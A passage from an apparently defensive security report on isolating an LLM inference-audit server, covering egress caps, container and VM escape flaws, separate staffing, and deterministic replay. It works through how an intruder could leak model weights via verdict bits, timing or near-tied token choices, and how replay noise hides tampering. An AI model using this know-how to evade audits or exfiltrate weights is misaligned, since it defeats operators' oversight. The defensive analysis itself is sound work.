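An intruder who controls the audit server could send out the weights disguised as verdicts. A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so at 100,000 checks a day and one bit per check, sending it would take about 219,000 years. The table shows how much faster this becomes when the server sends more detail. Its last two columns allow for compression, since Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could shrink weights 16-fold to 100-fold.

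| What leaves the audit server | Amount per day | Time to leak 1 TB | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per check | 12.5 kilobytes | 219,000 years | 13,700 years | 2,190 years |
| One 32-bit score per check | 400 kilobytes | 6,800 years | 430 years | 68 years |
| A 32-bit score for each of 500 tokens per check | 200 megabytes | 14 years | 10 months | 50 days |
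| Debug logs | 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 6 days | 1 day |

Per-token scores are riskier than they look once compression is taken into account, and ordinary debug logs would undo the isolation completely. Engineers who want details about a failed record should work inside the isolated area, or the server can reduce its results to one score per reply before sending anything.

An intruder could send a full bit per verdict only by choosing every verdict freely, which would make about half of them mismatches. If mismatches normally make up 1 per cent of verdicts, an intruder who kept to that rate to look normal could send only about 0.08 bits per verdict.

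The limit does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit key can leak through 256 verdicts, and at 100,000 checks a day the server produces that many in less than four minutes. The key that expands the seeds is on the audit server, so the operator should replace it regularly and keep no other important keys there.

The operator also has to count everything that leaves, not only the verdicts. An intruder could send extra bits by changing the order or timing of messages, or by using spare fields in the network protocol. A simple remedy is to send one file of fixed size at a fixed time, with the verdicts in ledger order. At one bit per check, the file for 100,000 checks would be 12.5 kilobytes.

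### Egress limits

The calculation above only holds if something outside the audit server enforces the limit, because an intruder could switch off a limit set in the server's own software. A physically slow connection is the most reliable choice. A line that carries 300 bits a second can deliver 100,000 one-bit verdicts in under six minutes, but it would take about 845 years of continuous use to carry 1 TB.

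In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt made the general case for such limits, arguing that they could stop the theft of weights even when an attacker controls every computer behind them. In his design, an inner data centre holds the weights and an outer one serves customers. A slow cable carries data outwards, and several independent devices, some built from unusual hardware, count the data passing through it. He gave this approach about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ruling out theft that doesn't involve physical entry, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

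His main uncertainty was how much text a model has to send to customers. Rinberg (2026) estimates in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB, so a thief could send out the whole model in about a day under a cap set at normal traffic. A commenter on the post suggested 1 to 10 TB for the model and the same range for each data centre's daily traffic, which leaves the ratio about the same.

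Compressing the replies before they leave would allow a lower cap. A language model can predict most of a text, and a method called arithmetic coding stores only what the model failed to predict. According to Rinberg, this shrinks typical chatbot replies to about 18 per cent of their size, or 9 per cent with models adapted to particular subjects, which raises the delay to five or ten days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more extreme method. A small model outside the barrier drafts an answer and improves it by asking the large model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. If this always worked, the delay would be about 250 days. In tests it corrected between 7 and 72 per cent, depending on the benchmark, of the answers that the small model got wrong and a larger one could get right, so it can't yet replace ordinary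 replies.

An audit server doesn't have this problem, because nobody outside needs to read long texts from it. Its daily verdicts are 80 million times smaller than a 1 TB model. It can also send them on a fixed schedule, whereas a cap on customer traffic has to be high enough for busy hours, which leaves unused capacity that an attacker can use at quiet times.

The limits that Anthropic announced in May 2025 were among more than 100 security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. The company's security systems can also block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. It said that setting the limits had also helped by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

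The standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and requires hardware to enforce the cap around any group of machines with direct access to the most sensitive models. The operator sets the cap based on the model's size and how long a theft it will tolerate. The standard assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that needs to leave, and calls for other controls where they are not. The assumption clearly holds for an audit server that sends one bit per check.

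### Holding replies or auditing them afterwards

The stricter option that Rinberg and colleagues describe is to hold each reply until it passes the audit. This can stop a detectable leak before any of it gets out, but it makes isolation much harder.

The audit server would have to check every reply instead of a small sample. Because replay is faster than generation, this would take roughly a fifth to a third as much hardware as the service itself. Because a customer is waiting, the server would also need a fast connection in both directions, which rules out an air gap.

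Holding replies until the audit server has checked them also lets data leak out faster. At ChatGPT's 2024 volume, a company would send about 270 million replies of 500 tokens a day, and one-bit verdicts on all of them could leak 1 TB in about 82 years. Customers expect to see text appear as the model writes it, so the company might release it ten tokens at a time, with a verdict for each piece. The same leak would then take about 600 days, or less than six weeks if the thief had compressed the weights 16-fold. A failed check delays the reply, so a compromised audit server could signal to an accomplice who is a customer by choosing which replies to fail, without the accomplice needing access to the verdicts.

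False alarms also affect customers. If the server wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of tokens and rejects any reply with a flagged token, it will reject about one honest 500-token reply in 20. Regenerating those replies with new seeds would let an intruder on the inference server keep getting new seeds by failing checks on purpose. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the number of attempts or regenerate the reply on another machine with the original seed.

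Auditing afterwards avoids all of this, but a fast thief may finish before the first verdict arrives. The compression results give a rough idea of how fast the theft could be. Text that compresses to 9 per cent of its size contains at most that much information, so an attacker who wants the replies to read naturally can hide no more than about 90 gigabytes in 1 TB of text a day. Weights of 1 TB compressed 16-fold come to 62.5 gigabytes, so an attacker who controlled every inference server and didn't mind being discovered the next day could take them in about 17 hours. With a tenth of the servers, it would take a week. In the worst case, a nightly audit could therefore be too late, while a company that audits every hour would lose about 4 gigabytes before the first batch closed.

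## Access controls, containers and virtual machines

The cheapest option is to run the audit server on a machine that also does other work, using the access controls and container that Rinberg and colleagues give as the minimum. How much these protect the server depends on who else can log in to the machine and what else runs on it.

Sharing hardware saves less than it seems to when the model is large. A typical eight-GPU server has 141 GB of memory per GPU, or 1,128 GB in total, so a 1 TB model nearly fills it. The company would therefore borrow a whole server from its inference pool for an hour or two a day. A small model can run on a server alongside other jobs.

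### Setting up access

The first step is to create accounts that exist only for the audit server and give each one as few rights as possible. The delivery account can add records to an inbox but can't read or delete them. The replay program can read the inbox and the weights, and can write verdicts. Among the staff, operators start and stop replays, maintainers propose changes, and the security team reads the verdicts. Nobody who administers the inference servers should have any of these roles. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends this kind of role-based access, along with a second login factor such as a physical key.

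Credentials should expire quickly. If a stolen access key expires after an hour rather than a year, the thief soon has to request another, and each request leaves an entry in the login records. Guo and Tomlinson recommend going further with "zero trust", which means checking the identity and permissions behind every request, even one from inside the data centre. Records delivered from the company's own network should therefore come with proof of their origin.

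Two people should approve any change to the replay code, the alarm threshold, the sampling method, the list of approved models or the firewall rules. The software has to refuse the change until someone other than its author has approved it. Guo and Tomlinson want such a technical mechanism for critical actions such as putting a new model into production. Changes to roles also need two approvals, because a maintainer who can appoint approvers alone could make a second account of their own an approver.

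The replay software arrives as an image, a packaged copy of the program and everything it needs to run. The company builds the image from vetted packages and signs it with a key kept on another machine, and the host runs only signed images. The alarm threshold belongs inside the image, so that nobody can change it without a new signature. The host mounts the image and the weights as read-only, and the program checks the hash of the weights when it starts, as RAND also advises. An intruder can still alter the running program in memory. A restart removes the alteration, so restarting every day is an easy precaution, though it won't help for long if the record that let the intruder in is still in the inbox.

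The network rules block all traffic except records coming in from the log and the verdict file going out to one address. Domain-name lookups stay blocked because an intruder can hide data in the names. As with the egress limit, a separate device, such as a firewall or network switch, should enforce the rules.

Finally, the operator copies the security logs to storage where entries can be added but not changed. RAND recommends unchangeable backups for log data in particular. These logs also count as outgoing data, so they need a fixed format and a cap on volume. At 10,000 entries of 200 bytes a day, an intruder who filled every entry with stolen data would need about 85 years to send out a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold. Many of the useful entries can come from the login service and the firewall, which don't hold the weights.

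### How a container works

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the Linux kernel restricts. Namespaces give the processes their own view of the machine, with a separate file tree, process list and set of network connections. A process in the container cannot directly open a file outside that view. Resource limits cap the memory and processor time the group can use, which stops a runaway replay from crowding out other jobs but does little to prevent theft.

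The kernel also filters system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, send a packet or do anything else outside its own memory. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls by default. A replay program needs relatively few calls, so its operator can write a much stricter filter. The program should also run as an ordinary user without any of the special privileges Linux can grant a process.

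The weak point is the shared kernel, which enforces all these restrictions. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user become root. According to SecurityWeek, it affected every Linux distribution released since 2017. Within days, the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw and urged federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks. Two weeks after the disclosure, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was still updating its patch schedule for the flaw and its variants (AWS, 2026). One variant didn't affect Amazon's version of Linux because it doesn't include the vulnerable kernel module, which is a good reason to remove every module the audit server doesn't use.

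Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* counts 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by October. That number overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign an identifier to almost any bug that might affect security. Slow patching is more worrying, as the latest Ubuntu release in October still had no fix for a flaw that let attackers escape from containers, which the security company Depthfirst had disclosed in August. Depthfirst advises users to stop treating containers as a security boundary and to move untrusted work into small virtual machines.

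### What a GPU adds

A program needs a driver to use a GPU, and much of the driver runs inside the kernel with full privileges. A replay program in a container uses the host's driver, so a flaw in that driver can expose the whole machine. Containers that use NVIDIA GPUs usually also need the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the GPU and its software libraries available inside each container as it starts. The toolkit does part of this work with root privileges on the host, so a flaw in it can give those privileges to the container.

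GPU memory is also a risk. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears it after a job, the next user may be able to read what is left, which on an audit server would be the weights. The operator should reset the GPUs before another job uses them and should never split one GPU between the audit server and anything else. Guo and Tomlinson also point to research in which attackers corrupted GPU memory and made a model much less accurate. On an audit server, such an attack could cause many false mismatches.

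### Escapes in 2025 and 2026

The most serious recent flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit was NVIDIAScape, which the security company Wiz demonstrated at a hacking contest in Berlin in 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious container could use the flaw to gain full root access to the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA received the report on 5 June, and the public advisory followed on 21 July, about six and a half weeks later (Zero Day Initiative, 2025).

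A year later the toolkit had another flaw, which could let an attacker run code and gain extra privileges. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5 and a publication date of 1 July. Version 1.19.1 fixes it, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround for anyone who can't install that version.

Similar problems have affected runc, the program that starts containers by default in both Docker and Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three flaws made public in November 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers* reports that attackers could use them to gain root access to the host. Updates were available within about a week of the announcement, but the announcement came more than seven months after an identifier for one of the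 flaws was reserved in March, according to the vulnerability database run by CIRCL (2025). Another runc flaw, published in July 2026, was minor. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), it could delete or create certain files on the host but didn't work under Docker.

Exploiting NVIDIAScape required a malicious container, and exploiting the three runc flaws of 2025 required a container started with unusual settings. An attacker who can only send records to the audit server can't do either if the host starts only signed images with fixed settings. The danger is greater when another team can run its own images on the same machine, because an attacker can escape from that team's container, become root on the host and read the audit server's memory. The signing rule therefore has to cover every job on the machine.

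An audit server is easier to patch than most systems because no customers are waiting for its output. The operator can shut it down on the day a serious flaw becomes public, let records collect in the log, and catch up after the update. This delays the verdicts, which matters if a thief is moving fast. The toolkit and runc do none of the model's arithmetic, but installing a new GPU driver might change that arithmetic slightly, so the operator should replay a set of known honest records before trusting new verdicts.

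### A second kernel in front of the first

gVisor, an open-source program from Google, adds a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls itself, passing a much smaller set on to the host. To escape, an intruder generally has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host that the remaining calls can reach. Much of the Linux kernel, including many of its rarely used modules, is then out of reach.

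gVisor provides weaker protection for a program that uses a GPU. It has no GPU driver of its own, so it checks the program's GPU requests and forwards them to the host's driver. A flaw in that driver can still expose the machine. gVisor is therefore better suited to the part of the audit server that reads incoming records, which needs no GPU.

The record reader should be separate from the replay program, because an intruder who takes over the replay program can falsify verdicts and read the weights without escaping its container or virtual machine. The operator can give the record reader its own container or virtual machine, with no access to the weights or the verdicts, and have it pass on only token numbers and settings. The replay program must still check what it receives, but an attacker has to compromise both programs.

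### Virtual machines with their own GPU

An intruder who exploits a flaw in a virtual machine's kernel gains control of that virtual machine only, and must then attack the hypervisor to reach the host. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, a part of the host's kernel, working with a program that imitates hardware such as disks and network cards. Amazon's Firecracker is one such program. It imitates very few devices and so contains less code to attack. Kata Containers runs each container, or small group of containers, inside a small virtual machine, and staff can keep using their normal container tools.

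For a replay, the host assigns entire GPUs to one virtual machine. The GPU driver then runs in the guest (the system inside the virtual machine), so a flaw in the driver no longer gives direct control of the host. The IOMMU, a part of the processor, has to be switched on to restrict each GPU to the guest's memory. Without that restriction, a GPU could read or overwrite memory anywhere on the machine. If a model is spread over several GPUs joined by a fast link, the guest should get all the GPUs on that link.

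Firecracker's developers originally left out PCI, the standard connection for GPUs, to keep the program small. The PCI code they added later has already had a serious flaw. Amazon warned in an April 2026 bulletin, listed in Zus Health's *Severe/Critical Security Bulletins in the Last 7 Days*, that a user inside the guest could crash Firecracker or run code on the host. Kata can instead use QEMU, an older program with well-established support for GPU assignment, but QEMU imitates many more devices and so has more code to attack.

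Researchers also escaped from virtual machines in 2026. *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026) reports that one flaw, Januscape, had been in KVM for about 16 years when developers patched it in June. It could give an attacker control of the host and every other virtual machine on it. An expert quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* said that most standard set-ups never use the faulty code, which runs mainly when one virtual machine is hosted inside another. An audit server doesn't need to nest virtual machines, so the operator should disable that feature.

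PwnEscape, a flaw disclosed in October, was in the host kernel's networking code. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that researcher Paulos Yibelo used it to run code as root on the host from inside a Firecracker guest. He had left out Firecracker's "jailer", a standard wrapper that would have limited the damage. Linux developers merged a fix on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing theirs at the end of the month. An audit guest without a network card would not have been exposed to this flaw. The host can instead supply the records on a read-only virtual disk and collect the verdicts from a second, very small one.

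Yibelo's team used an AI model for most of the reasoning and spent less than $700 on it. The figure leaves out the team's time and skill, but it suggests that attackers with far smaller budgets than a state's may soon be able to find such flaws. Virtual machines are still the stronger barrier, because hypervisors expose much less code than the full Linux kernel.

### What the stronger barriers cost

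These barriers slow down some operations far more than others. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Ethan Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long under gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing a file in storage outside gVisor took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles both system calls and file access. A replay loads the weights once and then spends nearly all its time on GPU arithmetic, which gVisor doesn't handle, so gVisor should slow it down much less.

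Virtual machines slow GPU work very little. John Paul Walters and colleagues reported in *GPU Passthrough Performance* (2014) that programs on a GPU assigned to a KVM virtual machine ran at 98 to 100 per cent of normal speed. Those tests are old and didn't include language models, so an operator should time its own replays with and without the virtual machine. Startup adds little time either. Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that a small virtual machine started in about an eighth of a second and needed less than 5 megabytes of extra memory.

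Even a large slowdown from a virtual machine would be acceptable. Suppose the server replays 12,460 records a day, each with 1,000 tokens of prompt and reply combined, and reads 5,000 tokens a second. It would finish in about 42 minutes. If the virtual machine halved that speed, the work would still take less than an hour and a half. The main drawback of a virtual machine is therefore the staff time needed to set up GPU assignment and keep another kernel patched.

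### Which attackers each form stops

The table applies to a server whose operator has followed the access procedure and installs patches promptly. "Contained" means the intruder can't get from the replay program to the rest of the machine.

| Set-up | Stolen password or ordinary employee | Hostile record that takes over the replay program | Hostile job on the same machine | Host administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
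| Access controls only | Mostly stopped | Not contained | Stopped only while the job lacks root access | Not stopped |
| Container | Mostly stopped | Contained, barring a flaw in the kernel or GPU driver | Stopped, barring a flaw in the kernel, driver, toolkit or runc | Not stopped |
| gVisor | Mostly stopped | Contained, barring flaws in both gVisor and the host, or one in the GPU driver | The same, if the other job also runs under gVisor | Not stopped |
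| Virtual machine with its own GPUs | Mostly stopped | Contained, barring a flaw in the hypervisor or host kernel | The same, if the other job also runs in a virtual machine | Not stopped |

The conditions in the fourth column are easy to miss. For example, putting only the audit server in a virtual machine gives little protection against a job that runs directly on the host, because that job needs to exploit only one kernel flaw to become root and read the guest's memory.

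A host administrator can get inside a container or an ordinary virtual machine without exploiting a flaw, because root access to the host reaches into both. Root access also lets the administrator switch off the signature check or bypass the software that enforces two-person approval. Defending against a host administrator takes separate hardware with its own staff, or a trusted execution environment. No access control, container or ordinary virtual machine therefore reaches SL3 on its own, though a container is probably enough for finding bugs and wrong settings.

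A compromised supplier can also get past all four. If a malicious package is already in the image when the company signs it, the host will run the package as approved software. Vetting packages reduces this risk, and the network rules limit what a malicious package can send out. A state service could use a compromised supplier together with an unpublished hypervisor flaw, and the operator should assume it would get through.

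### Common failures and their signs

The audit server may have separate accounts but still rely on the company's usual login service. Anyone who administers that service can reset an auditor's password or add themselves to an audit role. The operator would see a new role member, or a login soon after a password reset, with no approved request to explain it. A nightly script can compare the members of each role with the approved list. It should run on a machine that the login administrators don't control.

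Engineers often give a container access to a directory on the host because it is a quick way to move files. If the container can write to the wrong directory, an intruder can change programs that the host will later run as root. The most dangerous case is access to the container software's control connection, which is usually equivalent to root access. The operator can find this fault by listing the directories that the running container can access. Apart from the image itself, there should be only the weights and the records, both read-only, a scratch area and a place for the verdicts.

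Engineers often open a network port or give the container extra privileges for an afternoon to investigate a strange mismatch. If nobody reverses the change, it becomes a permanent security hole. Cybernews describes a kernel flaw, found by the AI system of the security company XBOW, that attackers could use only with network administration rights, which many privileged containers have. A forgotten exception shows up as a firewall rule with no expiry date, a container with more privileges than its approved settings allow, or more outgoing data than the verdict file accounts for. Exceptions should expire automatically, and the engineer can apply again if the work takes longer.

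A new kernel package normally has no effect until the machine restarts, so a host that has been running since before the fix is probably still vulnerable, even if the records show that it was patched. The operator should check the version of the running kernel, not the list of installed packages.

Backups can also undo the isolation. A company's normal backup system may copy the audit server's virtual disk, including the model weights, to storage that many more people can read. The obvious sign of this is a large, regular transfer from the host to the backup service. The company rarely needs such a backup, because it can rebuild the server from the signed image and the registered model release.

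## A separate machine with its own staff and software

A host administrator can defeat every setup in the previous section. The remedy is to give the audit server its own machine and then remove the other things it shares with the inference servers, one at a time. An attacker who breaks into either the audit server or the inference servers should have to start again to get into the other.

### Removing what the two servers share

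Hardware is the easiest part to separate. The audit server gets its own machine in a locked rack, with its own storage and management network. If the audit server and the server it audits share a management network, an attacker on that network can restart or reinstall both through their management controllers. The audit machine will be idle for most of the day, but lending it to another team would bring back the problems of a shared host.

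Nobody should hold administrator rights on both servers, even temporarily, and an administrator who changes teams should lose the old rights the same day. The two teams should report to different managers, since a manager in charge of both could order the same change on each server. The rule also covers AI agents. If one agent runs both servers, text that manipulates it on one will probably work on the other.

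The audit server also needs its own login service and its own way of recovering lost accounts. If the company's help desk can reset an auditor's password by email, anyone who controls the email system can get into the audit server.

Build machines turn source code into a finished program. Rinberg and colleagues list them among the places from which a thief could take weights. An attacker who alters a single build can also change the software on both servers. The audit team should therefore review the source code, build the program on its own machine and sign it with its own key.

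Suppliers are the hardest to separate, since both servers will probably run Linux and PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs. The audit team can buy its servers from a different maker and use a different Linux distribution. It can also wait a few weeks before installing updates that don't fix security flaws, because a malicious update may be discovered before it reaches the audit server.

This arrangement protects against a root administrator on the inference side, but not against the audit server's own administrators, who now have root access to a machine with a full copy of the weights.

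### Where to get clean software

The audit server needs serving software that an intruder hasn't altered. Rinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to get it, and an operator can combine them.

The company can keep a second inference stack in parallel with the main one. This is the easiest option to match with production because it runs the same code, but it also contains any tampering that happened before the company made the copy. Somebody has to update it with every production release, and Rinberg and colleagues expect that some companies will find it too costly.

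For those companies, they suggest using a version of the code from before the intruder arrived. If the intruder stayed hidden for a year, the company would have to use code more than a year old, which may not support the current model. If it does, it will probably round numbers differently. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that major updates to NVIDIA's mathematical libraries changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, while minor firmware differences changed nothing. Old code also contains old security flaws. An older version is therefore more useful for investigation than for daily checks. If the company keeps a signed copy of every release offline, it can replay old records on a clean version once it discovers an intrusion.

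A third option is for the audit team to use simple code, without most of the optimisations that make production software hard to read. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that the part that draws tokens takes a few dozen lines in a typical serving program. Alves and colleagues built EigenAI on llama.cpp, a compact open-source program, partly because its arithmetic is easy to audit. But even simple code usually calls NVIDIA's driver and mathematical libraries, some of which are closed-source. It also tends to add numbers in a different order from production, which creates noise.

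Finally, the company can run several audit servers under independent teams. If a mismatch on any one server triggers an investigation, an attacker has to control every server to hide tampering, but under a majority vote, two out of three are enough. Investigating every mismatch produces more false alarms, and a single compromised server can raise them at will. Each extra server also adds a copy of the weights to guard.

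### The price of being different

When the audit server's software or hardware differs from production, honest replies produce more mismatches. The operator then has to loosen the replay threshold to tolerate these mismatches, and an intruder can hide data within the same tolerance.

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much the environment can affect a model's replies. They sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed and merged the replies into a tree, which branches wherever identical replies first differ by a token. About 95 per cent of the points in the tree had only one continuation, 5 per cent had two and 0.2 per cent had more. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, 99.8 per cent had only one. They attributed much of the difference to the hosted service's changing load and hardware, but the comparison used only one prompt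 and two different models.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference could slow the theft of a model's weights. If every branching point let an intruder send one bit, the hosted model would leak 0.05 bits per token and the controlled one 0.002. At ChatGPT's 2024 volume, sending 1 TB of weights would take a little over three years with the hosted model and about 80 years with the controlled one. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut these times to about 11 weeks and five years.

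### Replaying across different hardware and software

Karvonen and colleagues directly tested the effect of using different machines. Their reference set-up was a single NVIDIA H200 GPU running vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. They also generated honest replies on four H200s sharing the work, on one A100 (an older GPU), on four A100s, and on an H200 running Transformers, Hugging Face's general-purpose library. They copied vLLM's method of drawing tokens into the Transformers set-up so only the model's arithmetic would differ. Each set-up answered the same 2,000 prompts, and the reference set-up replayed all the replies.

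The changes made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. About 99 per cent of tokens matched in every honest set-up, and the gaps between the logged token and the token the replay chose stayed small. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B were very different, as the table shows.

| Where the honest reply came from | Tokens matched | Gap exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 | How often an intruder could choose between two equally likely words |
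|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM (same as the replay) | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 98% | 0.72 | 35% |
| Four A100s, vLLM | 98% | 0.75 | 36% |
| One A100, vLLM | 97% | 4.02 | 96% |
| One H200, Hugging Face | 95% | 5.24 | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming that the operator tolerates every gap up to the size shown and that the model rates "big" and "large" as equally likely. At a temperature of 1, the seeded bonuses put the two words within a gap *g* of each other with probability tanh(*g*/2). When the words are that close, the intruder can send either one and pass. This almost never happens with identical machines, but with a single A100 on the production side, the intruder could choose nearly every time. A second test, such as the token's rank, wouldn't help here because both words rank near the top.

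The gaps leave out tokens that the sampling settings should have excluded. Those tokens made up 0.24 per cent of the Hugging Face run, compared with 0.01 per cent when the machines matched.

Karvonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the noise came from the model's design or from the serving software. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so a tiny rounding difference may send a token to a different sub-network. But that doesn't explain why four A100s matched the reference better than one did. An operator has to measure the noise on the actual pair of machines because a list of parts isn't enough to predict it.

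### What the noise hides

The extra noise also makes faults harder to find. When the two sides matched exactly, Karvonen and colleagues needed only a few thousand tokens to detect every fault they introduced. These included the small temperature change that they missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B when they accepted several kinds of GPU. When they also accepted the Hugging Face run, 8-bit working memory became hard to detect, because the honest run matched fewer tokens (95 per cent) than the faulty one (96 per cent). They could still detect 4-bit compression and a wrong seed in every case.

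The results are AUC scores, where AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random faulty batch of tokens as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The near-perfect detection of 4-bit compression mentioned earlier was an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. An operator who wants few false alarms needs more tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score for only the part of the ROC curve with false positives below 1 per cent was 0.79 after 100 tokens, 0.98 after 300 and 1.00 after 1,000.

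One of their simulated faults resembles what a careful intruder might do. In 1 per cent of positions, the software ignored the seed and picked at random between the model's top two tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with several kinds of GPU accepted, the average gap didn't reveal this. A score that counted only the widest gaps, about one in 10,000, detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, about 20 replies of 500 tokens each. Operators should therefore compute several scores from the same replay.

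Some mismatches come from differences in the prompt rather than in the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues also checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Three diverged clearly from the reference, and at least two of those were using an older chat template, the standard text that software wraps around each user's message. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Llama 3.2. Its template normally inserts the current date, so a test that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. In those tests, this alone made up to 37.6 per cent of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs. An audit team that writes its own formatting code could easily run into either problem. Logging the exact token numbers that went into the model avoids both.

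### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Matching tokens provide little information about how the model computed them, so token checks need hundreds or thousands of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also tested a method that compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token. The layer they used usually has at least 4,096 activations, too many to log for every token, so the inference server multiplies them by a random matrix to get a fingerprint of 1 to 64 numbers. The audit server does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations shows up in the fingerprints.

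On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 after two tokens and perfectly after four. Detecting 8-bit working memory took about 16 tokens. The fingerprints took up 25 to 75 per cent less space than those of TOPLOC, an earlier method. Differences in hardware increase the storage needed here too. To detect 8-bit working memory with an AUC of 0.999, the log needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s and 7.25 bytes when the replies came from an A100.

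Fingerprints are good for finding faults but can't stop weight theft on their own, because they show that the model processed a text but not that it generated it. An intruder could write a reply containing hidden data, run the genuine model over it and log a valid fingerprint. Unlike the token check, fingerprinting also requires changes to the production software.

### Making the replay exact

Deterministic inference removes the noise by making both machines perform the same additions in the same order. Every bit then agrees, so any mismatch is evidence of a fault or an intruder. The batch-invariant software from Thinking Machines Lab makes inference deterministic on a single type of GPU.

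Alves and colleagues go further with EigenAI, where each request specifies the whole environment. It names its container by hash, so nobody can substitute a newer version with the same name. The software also avoids operations whose order can vary. In a test on two H100 machines, all 10,000 runs agreed to the last bit. Faulty memory had caused differences during earlier testing, until the team switched on error correction. Between an A100 and an H100, no runs agreed, but the comparison covered the model's raw scores, which differed by only about one part in ten million. Many of the chosen tokens may still have been the same.

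However, the slowdown falls on the inference servers, where customers notice it. The overhead of about 60 per cent mentioned earlier is one of the higher estimates. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's software and says that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. Alves and colleagues measured their matrix multiplication at 95 to 98 per cent of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. The slowdown also depends on how the server handles mixed traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in eleven needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower software and throughput fell by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size and shape of each batch instead of replacing the software, and ran 15 to 324 per cent faster than batch-invariant inference.

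A deterministic mode may also leave rounding differences between generating a reply and reading it in one pass. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores from the two methods. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, all 384 comparisons agreed on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B only 5 or 192 agreed, depending on a software option. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, has a formal proof and passed every test on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than ordinary serving. An operator should run the same comparison on its own model before relying on exact matches.

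Cankaya proposes a way to get exact matches without slowing the service. With unmodified software, he got identical results whenever he fixed the type of GPU, the software versions and the batch size, even on GPUs from different cloud providers, except with some compressed models. The inference server would only need to log one extra number per step, the batch size. The audit server, however, would have to recreate those batch sizes and work through the reply token by token, which is slower than processing it in a single pass. An intruder on the inference server could also log false batch sizes, and might try different ones until a near-tie between tokens produced the result they wanted.

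Rinberg and colleagues mention a less demanding partial fix. When several tokens are almost tied, the inference server could pick one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Rounding would then change the chosen token less often, but the server would need to do a little extra computation.

### Do identical stacks bring back the shared weakness?

EigenAI requires everyone to use the same container, driver and GPU, which removes the noise but also means that one poisoned driver or library reaches every machine. Tampering that reached both the production server and the audit server would pass even an exact check, and the match would give the company more reason to trust the result.

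Exact replay only requires both sides to use the same weights, number format, order of additions and rule for drawing tokens. The logins, the record reader, the program that compares tokens and most of the operating system can differ. The two sides can share the arithmetic code without sharing a build pipeline if each team builds the program from the same reviewed source and they compare the hashes of the results. If the build process is repeatable, mismatched hashes expose a tampered build machine, but this check can't catch a malicious change in the source that both teams overlooked.

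The hardware may soon not have to be identical. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix-multiplication software whose order of additions depends only on the size of the matrices. It also avoids tensor cores, the specialised circuits that round differently in each generation of NVIDIA GPU. All seven of their test calculations gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100, while none did on all three with LayerCast, the best earlier method. The new software ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is slow. Other parts of the model, such as attention, can still give different results on different GPUs.

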